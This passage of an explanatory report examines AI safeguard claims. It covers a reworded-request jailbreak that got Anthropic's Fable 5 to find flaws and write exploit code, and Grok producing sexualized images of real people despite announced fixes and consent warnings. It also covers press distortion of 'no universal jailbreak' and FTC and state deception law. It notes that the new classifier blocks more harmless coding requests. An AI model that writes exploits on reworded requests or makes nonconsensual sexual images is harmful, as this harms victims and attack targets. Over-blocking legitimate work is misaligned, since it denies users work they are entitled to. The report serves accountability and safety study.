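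An administration official added that the government did not consider other models national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. This partly answers Anthropic's argument that other models could find the same flaws. If a bypass works on a much stronger model, an official has reason to worry about what an attacker will get from that model next, even if the first results are ordinary.

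Anthropic published its fullest reply on June 30. It had tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also gotten Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models and involved only routine defensive work.

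The comparison is good evidence that the material in Amazon's report would have given attackers little. It is weaker evidence about what attackers could have gotten by rewording other requests, because it covers only the flaws in that report. The exploit code is also hard to describe as "routine defensive work". Anthropic had not mentioned the code on June 12, and a list it published after the relaunch includes exploit development among the tasks that Fable 5 should refuse. The draft severity scale published with that list gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools, however easy it is. Amazon's finding was trivial by that measure, but Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and had a stake in the result.

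Several independent experts agreed with Anthropic about the order. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and said that Anthropic was not paying her. Fortune reported that she found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Defenders ask AI models for this kind of help every day, and she told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison, that she had seen "the model working as intended".

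Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). According to SC Media's summary, the signers argued that the jailbreak unlocked only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability. They also thought that cutting off the models would hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers don't follow the rules.

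The signers called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic had advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. If the signers were right, the bypass mattered less, but Anthropic had also exaggerated the danger that its safeguards were meant to contain.

Some critics questioned the government's motives. Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic and willingness to loosen other export controls, according to CyberScoop. Sacks denied that the order was connected to an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

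*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the think tank CNAS published two weeks after the order, described the severity of the bypass as still contested and noted that nobody had used export controls against an AI model before. It recommended a standing process in which government experts reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other models and rate the danger before anyone decides on a response. No such process existed in June, so the published comparison with other models came from the company whose product was at stake.

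On the public evidence, Amazon's findings were minor and the order was out of proportion to them, though officials may have had other evidence that they have not published. Anthropic bears some responsibility for the alarm. At launch it said that the weaker model would answer whenever its classifiers detected a request "related to cybersecurity". It did not publish a detailed list until after the relaunch. The list showed that Anthropic meant Fable 5 to help fix simple flaws, and that it was not much concerned if Fable 5 found flaws that other models could find. In June, an official could reasonably have taken Amazon's result as proof that the safeguards did not work as described.

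### The return, and "over 99%"

Anthropic's representatives went to Washington for talks, and over the next two weeks the company reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to detect the behavior described in Amazon's report.

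According to Anthropic, the new classifier stops the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The company also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of the office's view. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and opened a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks.

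Anthropic was clear that the 99% figure covers a single technique. But someone who remembers only "99% blocked" will probably think of jailbreaks in general, and the figure is almost no evidence about those. A classifier trained on one known attack should do well against that attack. Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defenses and found that near-perfect results against old attacks can collapse once attackers adapt. The bypass consisted of rewording, so varying the wording is the obvious way to test the fix, but Anthropic did not report how far its testers had done this.

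It also didn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether the figure rests on 200 tries or 20,000. If 1% of tries got through and each try were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, retrying would gain the attacker little. This claim matters more than the percentage, but Anthropic published no results to support it.

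The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how many. Moussouris titled her July blog post "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

The figure means little under either side's account of the bypass. If the technique led only to routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintained, blocking it makes the public little safer and hinders the people doing that work. Officials believed it exposed a dangerous weakness, in which case other versions of the technique may still work after one is blocked. The fix ended the dispute, but it did not show that Fable 5 had become much harder to misuse.

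### How the claim changed as others repeated it

Most people learned of Anthropic's claim from the press. Some reporters kept it nearly intact. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* repeated that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* also reported the UK institute's early progress and quoted security researcher Sally Vincent, who warned that such claims describe a single moment.

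Other coverage left out these qualifications, and sometimes Anthropic's own statements did too. ITPro quoted the company as saying that outside testers "also failed to find universal jailbreaks", with no mention of the institute or that the finding was limited to long agentic tasks. CyberScoop wrote that internal and external teams had spent 1,000 hours testing Fable 5, which combines separate tests and attributes to Fable 5 a bounty that was run on Opus 4.8.

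SecurityWeek changed the meaning of Anthropic's claim most, reporting that independent testers had "failed to uncover critical bypasses". Anthropic had claimed only that its testers had found no universal jailbreaks, and a jailbreak can be critical without being universal. People could disagree about whether Trajectory's Firefox attack was critical, but a reader of SecurityWeek's sentence would not expect it to exist.

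After the shutdown, Quartz reported that the US government, the UK institute and outside organizations had tested the models for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Quartz followed Anthropic's June 12 statement without adding to the claim, and so repeated the statement's omission.

The strongest versions of the claim presented test results as a guarantee. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described safeguards that "prevent everyday coders" from using the model to hack infrastructure. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier took the guardrails as meant to stop anyone from using Fable 5 to create cyberattacks, and observed that people had bypassed them within days. Anthropic had said outright that it could not offer such a guarantee. Yet it had also called Fable 5 a model "we've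 made safe for general use", and written beside a chart that its classifiers "prevent Fable from making any progress" on a set of hacking tests. According to the note under the chart, nobody in those tests had tried to evade the safeguards.

Exaggeration also worked against Anthropic. ServeTheHome called the bypass in Amazon's report a "universal jailbreak", although Anthropic had described it as narrow and non-universal. Anthropic does not control what journalists write, but its claim depended on a technical word most readers did not know, and both kinds of error came from missing its meaning.

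On its product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a later version of the model, Anthropic offers "robust safeguards for cybersecurity and biology" but doesn't mention universal jailbreaks or hours of testing. It explains that less capable models answer many of the questions that the safeguards flag. Teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for looser settings. Customers can see whether their questions go to a weaker model, but they can't check in the same way whether the safeguards are "robust". Unlike "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours", the word also doesn't indicate which test to ask about.

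## Grok's image restrictions: an announced fix and what retesting found

Outsiders needed only an account and a photograph to test the limits on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whereas testing Claude Fable 5's safeguards took skill, time and often special access. xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), also built Grok into Musk's social network X, and in December 2025 it gave all users tools for generating and editing images.

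From late December, users asked Grok's public account on X to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok.

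xAI promised early on that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Few users probably expected strict safeguards from a chatbot marketed this way, but in January Musk's companies began to announce some.

### What X said it had blocked

The first restriction came on Friday, January 9, when Grok's account announced that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". Fortune (2026) took this to mean that the vast majority of users had lost the feature, and noted that the company could in theory identify paying users more easily if they misused it. But the announcement was true only of X. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), published the same day, reported that people could still make pictures in the standalone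 Grok app without a subscription.

On the night of Wednesday, January 14, X's Safety account announced a broader fix with three separate restrictions. X said it had taken "technological measures to prevent the Grok account from allowing" edits that show real people in revealing clothing, and that the measures applied to all users (TechSpot, 2026; Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

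| What X restricted | On which product | For whom | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing images of real people to show revealing clothing, such as bikinis | The Grok account on X | All users, including paying ones | No geographic limit stated |
| Creating or editing any image | The Grok account on X | Users without a paid subscription | No geographic limit stated |
| Generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | The Grok account and "Grok in X" | All users | Only where such images are illegal |

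The Grok account replies to people in public posts. "Grok in X" is the chatbot that users open inside the social network. The ban on editing, the strongest of the three restrictions, named only the account. The third covered both the account and Grok in X, but X didn't specify where it considered the images illegal. None of the three named the standalone app or website.

Bloomberg had pointed out the same gap in the first restriction five days earlier, so X and xAI had public notice of it. That makes an oversight less plausible, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead.

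Press reports tended to broaden the claim. Gujarat Samachar's *Elon Musk’s X to stop Grok AI from undressing images after backlash* (2026) opened by saying that Grok would stop editing photographs of real people in this way, without mentioning the Grok account. *X says Grok will no longer edit images of real people* described all of Grok's image features as moving behind the paywall, whereas TechSpot described a limit on the Grok account on X. Most readers would not have known that "Grok" and "the Grok account" differed. The accuracy of X's statement depended on that difference, much as Anthropic's claim about Fable 5 had depended on the word "universal".

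### What testers found

Outsiders began contradicting the announcement within a day. On January 15, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that people could still use Grok on X to undress people in existing photographs, and TechSpot mentioned reports that the restriction was easy to bypass. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* found that X seemed to have added some limits on its own network, but the standalone app and website still produced "undress" images in tests by WIRED, researchers and other journalists. Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026) reported that users could still get such images from Grok on Friday evening, two days after the announcement.

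Some users, however, complained to WIRED's reporters that they could no longer make these images. A company may need hours or days to roll out a change to everyone, which could explain some of the conflicting reports on X itself. A gradual rollout doesn't excuse the wording, though, because X wrote that it had already taken the measures.

People could check this claim so quickly because anyone can see whether a picture shows a person in a bikini. A tester who gets an answer about chemical weapons from a model may need an expert to judge whether it would work. X had also claimed to prevent the edits outright, so a few successful ones through the Grok account would show that the measures did not yet work for everyone.

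Reuters carried out the most detailed retest, which appears in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked it to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and made up scenarios in which the subject was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. The published examples are plain requests, without the disguised wording used in jailbreaks.

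Reuters tested Grok in two batches after the announcement. Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%). On January 27 and 28, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). These figures don't measure how often Grok would have complied before the fix.

Reuters could not tell whether the lower second rate came from a change to Grok or from chance. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this wide would still appear in roughly one comparison in ten. That calculation assumes every prompt is independent, but a reporter's follow-up requests are not. The second batch is still more damaging than the first because X had had almost two weeks to finish any rollout, and Grok complied two times out of three.

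In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that they would use the image to degrade the person. So Grok often complied despite an explicit warning. The counts don't show whether warnings made it refuse more often, because that would require knowing how many prompts with the same warnings failed.

It was also not clear that a safeguard caused every failure to produce the requested image. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In other cases, it gave no response, returned a generic error or drew a different person, and Reuters could not always establish why. An attack success rate based on these tests would count any technical faults as successful defenses.

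The reporters also tried identical or nearly identical prompts on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce images. This comparison matters more than the exact percentages for Grok because it shows that companies already had ways to block such requests, at least when the user openly described the lack of consent.

The results are less conclusive about whether X's statement was false. Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing nearly as many of the images, so the restriction on the account seems to have had a large effect. The chatbot, however, kept complying with requests. Only one of X's three restrictions covered the chatbot, and it applied only inside X and only in places where the images were illegal.

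One reporter in London, for example, got Grok to put a male colleague in a bikini after explaining that the colleague would hate it. X's third restriction failed if the reporter was using Grok inside X and X counted the UK among the places where such images are illegal; otherwise, the image is consistent with everything X promised. X did not name those places, which makes this part of its claim almost impossible for outsiders to check.

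Reuters sent the companies detailed questions about the images and any changes between the two batches. xAI repeatedly sent a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies," without identifying any mistake in the test. Neither company answered the questions.

### What regulators did after hearing of the fix

Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after the January 14 announcement. Other governments welcomed the change or withheld judgment, but the three best-known investigations all continued.

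California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on the day X announced the fix and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. He demanded that the company stop creating, or helping others create, sexually explicit images of minors and of people who had not consented, and gave it five days to confirm what steps it was taking (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). His office's press release describes the material as "potentially illegal" and does not accuse X or xAI of misdescribing their safeguards.

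The Reuters retest doesn't show that xAI defied this letter, because Bonta's demand concerned sexually explicit material and the reporters asked for neither full nudity nor explicit sex acts. X's own restriction went further than the letter by covering bikinis, but it left out the standalone app, which the letter did not exempt. When Reuters published its results, Bonta's office said its investigation was "still very much underway". No later finding or lawsuit from the office had come to light by early December 2026.

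Attorneys general from 35 states asked xAI how it planned to prevent nonconsensual images of people in revealing clothing or suggestive poses. To answer, xAI would have to explain how the safeguard worked, which its January 14 announcement had not done.

The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation on January 12, before the main announcement. The law firm CMS notes in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* that Ofcom called the fix a "welcome development" on January 15 but kept investigating. Ofcom is asking whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected people from it. X could have breached those duties in December even if its January statements were true.

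Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, reports no findings on Grok. Ofcom had found a separate fault that let some accounts see pornography without proof of age, and X made immediate changes after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside its questions about protecting children from pornography and other harmful content, and narrowed the case to illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

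Unlike journalists, Ofcom can test X's account of the fix by sending information requests that the company must answer accurately and completely or face fines. But the fix left out the standalone Grok service, and Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate that service for producing illegal images, because the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover the way it generates them. Even if Ofcom cleared X, its finding wouldn't cover the Grok app and website, where WIRED found the problem continuing.

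Before the fix was announced, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called Grok's output illegal and "appalling", Fortune (2026) reported. After the announcement, the Commission promised only to "carefully assess these changes". On January 26 it opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. In December 2026, Vergnolle still wrote of the investigation as undecided.

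Vergnolle criticizes what X told regulators before the scandal. X did not assess Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it has published under the act, even though it had built the chatbot into its platform. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and judged the controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. If so, X left out a major source of the risk it claimed to assess. X may have read the law differently, and the Commission has not publicly settled the question. Separate EU rules govern misleading information given to regulators.

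None of these three authorities has published a finding that X's January statements were false, or a final ruling on the harm. The most direct challenge to the statements came on November 23, 2026, when Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX, SpaceXSI and related companies under state consumer protection laws. Baltimore had sued in March under its own consumer protection ordinance, according to the city's *Complaint* (2026).

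Virginia alleges that X's January statements about the fix were "false, deceptive or misleading", because people could still make the images through the standalone app and website. Its complaint says of the January 9 paywall that "it simply made that generation profitable". Virginia also alleges that users openly traded jailbreaks for Grok and that the companies were slow to respond. The state is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation. Both states rely heavily on journalists' investigations, according to Rankin, so the quick tests that xAI dismissed may become evidence in court.

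SpaceXSI replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool, and that it takes action against accounts and notifies the police. The parts of the reply that Rankin quotes don't address whether the January statements were accurate.

X's obvious defense is that it named the Grok account and "Grok in X" and promised nothing about the Grok app. Virginia can respond that most people know of only one Grok. Someone who had read that Grok would no longer undress people in photographs had little reason to suspect that the same request might still work on Grok's own website.

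## Federal consumer law and claims about AI performance

Virginia's case against X depends on what ordinary people understood "Grok" to mean, and deception cases under federal consumer law depend on a similar question. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, so enforcement depends on the FTC, although most states have similar laws.

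### The test for deception

The FTC first has to find a representation, an omission or a practice. Express claims are easy to identify because the company wrote them down, but implied claims take more work. Suppose Corvane, the invented AI company from earlier sections, publishes a chart of blocked attacks without mentioning that it tested only its chat app. Business customers may conclude that Corvane's other products are just as well protected. Sayyed (2026), who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that the agency can rely on its own reading if the implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers understand the advertisement that way. The FTC can also act against half-truths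 and other silence that leaves a false impression.

The statement must also be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. The FTC also judges advertising aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. "No universal jailbreak" might therefore mislead parents who see it on a poster, but not bank security teams who know the term and read it in a sales document.

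Finally, the claim must be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes this of express claims and of implied claims about central matters such as safety or performance. It has promised to take special care before concluding that other implied claims are material.

Sayyed also notes that the FTC looks closely before it files a complaint about a product that is cheap, often bought and easy to judge, because disappointed customers go elsewhere. Sayyed thinks this describes many AI services. It fits their safeguards poorly, however, because a subscriber who soon learns whether a chatbot writes good emails may never find out whether it would resist a determined attacker.

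Intent is not part of the test. If Corvane's marketing staff carelessly overstate a claim, the company breaks the law, just as it would if an executive had lied.

### Claims without evidence

The FTC can also win without proving a claim false. Under the substantiation rule, a company that makes a factual claim about its product without evidence has misled buyers about its basis for the claim, even if the claim turns out to be true.

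The rule makes claims about safeguards easier to challenge. The FTC needs only Corvane's test records from before it advertised to prove that the company had no basis for its claim. The FTC would need experts to break the model to prove that it does not withstand expert attackers, and Corvane could reply that it had since fixed the weakness.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the claim. In its 1984 policy statement, the FTC said it considers factors including the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting evidence and the amount that experts consider reasonable. A claim that a safeguard prevents a model from helping with biological weapons should therefore need strong evidence, because the harm could be enormous. Since the retests by Nasr and colleagues, few experts would accept that blocking a fixed list of old jailbreaks proves a safeguard can resist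 skilled people. But the field has no standard test, and a company could argue that its own method was reasonable at the time.

### Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado

The FTC has applied these rules to several companies that advertised how well their AI detects things. Three of the cases are closely relevant to safeguards. All three companies settled without admitting the allegations, so no court decided whether the FTC was right.

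Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered walk-through scanners for the entrances of schools, stadiums and other buildings. The FTC sued the company in November 2024, alleging that it falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. The complaint described a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

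The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting how well its scanners detect weapons, how often they give false alarms and what its tests found. Evolv also had to let certain school customers cancel their contracts. The company said the case was about past marketing, not whether its system was useful.

Safeguard classifiers involve the same trade-off. If Corvane advertises that its classifier stops nearly every attack and rarely interferes with ordinary use, it should have measured both rates at the same setting.

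IntelliVision Technologies advertised its facial recognition software as having one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias", and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for the accuracy and bias claims, and that it had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them. The FTC describes the bias claims as "false, misleading, or unsubstantiated", which covers both ways of proving a violation. The final order, from January 2025, bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing.

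IntelliVision also claimed that nobody could trick its software with a photograph or video of a face. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this too, and the order covers such claims. This is the closest claim in the three cases to one about jailbreaks, because it concerns people who are deliberately trying to defeat the system.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, supported the IntelliVision settlement in a separate statement. He noted that people use "bias" in different senses and that IntelliVision had not explained which one it meant, so it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation. The same reasoning would apply to a company that advertises protection against "attacks" or "jailbreaks" without defining those terms.

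Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, barely better than chance. Workado said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to work well only on academic writing.

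The FTC's order, finalized in August 2025, bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of its detection tools without competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep that evidence, notify customers of the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance.

If the FTC was right about Workado, a safeguard developer could easily make the same mistake by advertising a classifier's score on the kind of prompts it was trained on.

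### Three invented claims

Suppose Corvane puts three statements on its website: "refuses harmful requests", "blocks 99% of attacks" and "industry-leading safety".

"Blocks 99% of attacks" is the claim most open to legal challenge. It is an express claim about safety, so the FTC would presume it material, and readers will infer from the precise number that somebody measured it. Corvane would need a test that supports 99% for the attacks customers have in mind. If it only ran published jailbreaks through an automated program, it is in roughly the same position as Workado was.

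Even a sound test might not support the claim as people understand it. Many readers will take it to mean that 99 out of 100 attackers fail. Corvane probably counted attempts, and an attacker who can retry has a much higher than 1% chance of succeeding. Both readings seem reasonable, so Corvane could be liable for the false one.

The FTC could also challenge "Refuses harmful requests", but it would have more to prove. The sentence contains no number and no "all" or "always", and most people know that software sometimes fails. Suppose Corvane's model refuses nearly every plain request for help with a crime but often complies when the user rewords it. Corvane will argue that its statement describes plain requests. The FTC would have to show that reasonable consumers also expect the model to refuse reworded requests, and it might need a survey to do so. Its case would be stronger if Corvane made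 the statement on a page for parents of teenagers, because teenagers can be expected to keep trying after a refusal. It would be strongest if one of Corvane's products didn't refuse harmful requests at all.

"Industry-leading safety" is probably puffery when it stands alone, because no test measures safety as a whole and customers are used to companies calling themselves leaders. But if Corvane prints the words above a chart that ranks models by attack success rate, it is claiming to have the lowest rate and needs evidence that the rates are comparable. The FTC demanded proof of IntelliVision's claim to "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market," which sounds like ordinary boasting but describes something measurable.

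### Whether fine print helps

A footnote to the 99% claim that reads "Based on internal testing. Results may vary." would do very little to protect Corvane. The FTC and the courts have long held that small print does not correct a false impression created by a headline. A disclaimer has to be clear and prominent enough to change what people believe. This one also leaves out which attacks Corvane tested.

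The same problem affects the general warnings that chatbots carry. The Future of Free Speech (2026), a free-expression group, argues that the FTC cannot treat aspirational marketing as a guarantee when the company expressly warns that answers may be inaccurate. That is a fair point about slogans, but such a warning does not address whether an attacker can get accurate and dangerous answers.

A qualification helps most when it narrows the claim and appears beside it in type of similar size. Corvane could write: "Blocked 99% of 5,000 automated attempts using published jailbreaks. We did not test attackers who adapt." If the figures are right, this is unlikely to mislead readers. A qualification can't fix a claim that it directly contradicts, such as "screens every answer" with a note that business customers' answers go unscreened.

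Companies may hope that a system card will serve as the disclaimer. Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5, for example, left the details of the UK institute's single-question jailbreak to the system card. By the FTC's standard, details in a long technical document would do little to correct a wrong impression that ordinary readers had already formed, though professional buyers might be expected to look. In Anthropic's favor, it wrote in the post itself that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and a prominent statement like that can change what readers expect.

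### The July 2026 proposal

A newer and more disputed FTC policy, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed on July 1, is aimed at companies that alter a model's answers without telling users. This is almost the opposite of overstating safeguards, where a company tells users that the model will refuse more than it does. Under this policy too, companies could avoid a violation through prominent disclosure.

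The FTC says AI companies have led consumers to expect the best answer that technology and resources allow, so a company that deliberately steers answers toward some other goal without disclosing it is likely deceiving them. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in its answer to a factual question. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to issue such a statement as part of an effort against state AI laws. The FTC argues that complying with a state law does not excuse deception and that federal law may override a state law that requires it.

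Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would not treat hallucinations, false answers caused by models' technical limits, as violations in themselves. A company could still be liable for misstating how often they occur. If the FTC treated jailbreaks the same way, a safeguard's failure alone would not count as deception, but the company could be liable for misstating how often the safeguard fails.

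Read broadly, the proposal would cover safeguards themselves, because a refusal or a deliberately limited answer serves a goal that the user didn't choose. An FTC footnote exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. Sayyed objects that the FTC gives no reason, under its own deception test, for treating these refusals differently from other undisclosed steering.

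The exemptions also leave gaps. It isn't clear that the footnote would protect a safeguard that blocks technical writing about dangerous pathogens, because much of that writing is legal to publish and the safeguard may have nothing to do with cybersecurity. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) assumes that consumers expect models to withhold dangerous or criminal information. If that's right, an ordinary refusal doesn't mislead them, even without an exemption.

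A visible refusal is also less risky than a hidden change. Someone whose question is refused knows it and can look elsewhere. If Corvane instead instructed its model to give vague or subtly wrong answers to suspicious biology questions, an innocent student could rely on those answers without knowing they had been made worse. ZwillGen quotes the FTC's test as whether a company set out "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective", and Corvane's instruction would seem to meet it. Fable 5's safeguards also give some users a weaker answer, from an older model, but customers can see when this happens. Corvane could disclose that it limits some biology answers and still keep the triggering rules private, since publishing them would help attackers.

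The proposal has drawn strong objections. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that every model reflects its developers' choices, so there is no unaltered version against which the FTC could measure distortion. They also think the FTC would violate the First Amendment by deciding which answers are accurate enough, but they accept that it may police AI companies' marketing claims. ZwillGen would have the agency rely on whether companies can substantiate what they say about their systems. Overstated claims about safeguards would therefore remain open to challenge even if the proposal failed.

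The FTC voted 2–0 to release the proposal for comment, and the comment period ended on July 31. The Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August, and no final version had been found by early December. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) points out that the proposal is not a rule and creates no new legal duties by itself. It indicates how the FTC intends to use existing law. Sayyed has asked for the final version to make clear that safety training and refusals are lawful if they follow policies the company has disclosed.

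### Money, priorities and jailbreaks

The FTC has limited power to make a company pay. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains that when a company has violated only the FTC Act, the agency must first win a final order in its own administrative proceedings and then sue in federal court. There it must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that overclaims honestly but carelessly can therefore break the law without having to pay anything.

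Settlements avoid these steps. In May 2026, CMG Media and two smaller marketing firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over an AI tool that supposedly listened to conversations through smart devices to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that they had no such tool and were reselling email lists. An order without a payment can matter too, because a company that later violates it faces civil penalties. The threat of those penalties would probably deter a large AI company more than a first settlement would.

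By DLA Piper's count, the CMG case was the thirteenth since 2024 in which the FTC accused a company of AI-washing, or making false or exaggerated claims about AI. (The Securities and Exchange Commission brings its own cases when companies make such claims to investors.) Seven of the latest eight FTC cases involved claims made to other businesses, so a safeguard claim in a sales document for corporate customers would be the kind of claim the FTC usually pursues.

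The typical defendant in FTC cases over AI claims bears little resemblance to a leading AI developer. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) describes Growth Cave, which promised software that would automate nearly all the work of running an online course. According to the FTC, users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages by hand. Ferguson told Congress in April 2026 that the agency was going after "bad actors who undermine innovation through deception". A case over a misleading omission from an otherwise careful launch post would be harder to prove and perhaps less attractive to bring.

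The FTC has also become more reluctant to punish a developer for what its users do. In December 2025 it canceled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson, who had dissented from the original settlement, objected to penalizing a company for other people's potential misuse of a general-purpose tool. By that reasoning, a successful jailbreak would not by itself make the developer liable, but a false claim that jailbreaks don't work could, because the developer made the claim.

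None of the cases that Sayyed and DLA Piper describe concerns resistance to jailbreaks, and IntelliVision's claim about photographs and videos is still the closest comparison. However, the FTC has started to examine the leading developers. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms*, reported an investigation on September 30, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported formal demands for information. A subpoena does not accuse a company of wrongdoing, but if the FTC obtains the companies' safeguard test records, it can compare them with what the companies told the public. A serious mismatch could be enough for a case under the substantiation rule.

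## State lawsuits over OpenAI's safety assurances

Between June and November 2026, before the FTC had finished its investigation, attorneys general from at least eleven states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT or the way the company tests its models. All of them accused it of misleading people about safety. State consumer protection laws mostly resemble the federal ban on deception, but unlike the FTC, a state can often ask for penalties in its first lawsuit.

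### Florida and "safe by default"

Florida sued first, on June 1. Attorney General James Uthmeier brought ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, against several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint opens with a screenshot of ChatGPT's parental controls policy that reads "Built with safety in mind," News From The States reported. Florida replies "Not so" in the first numbered paragraph.

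In its *Complaint* (2026), Florida also quotes OpenAI's LinkedIn statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and its website's description of safety as "core to our mission". The state objects to advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm or plan someone's self-care, and to Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It connects these claims about ability to safety by arguing that people who believe them will trust ChatGPT's medical advice, which can be wrong.

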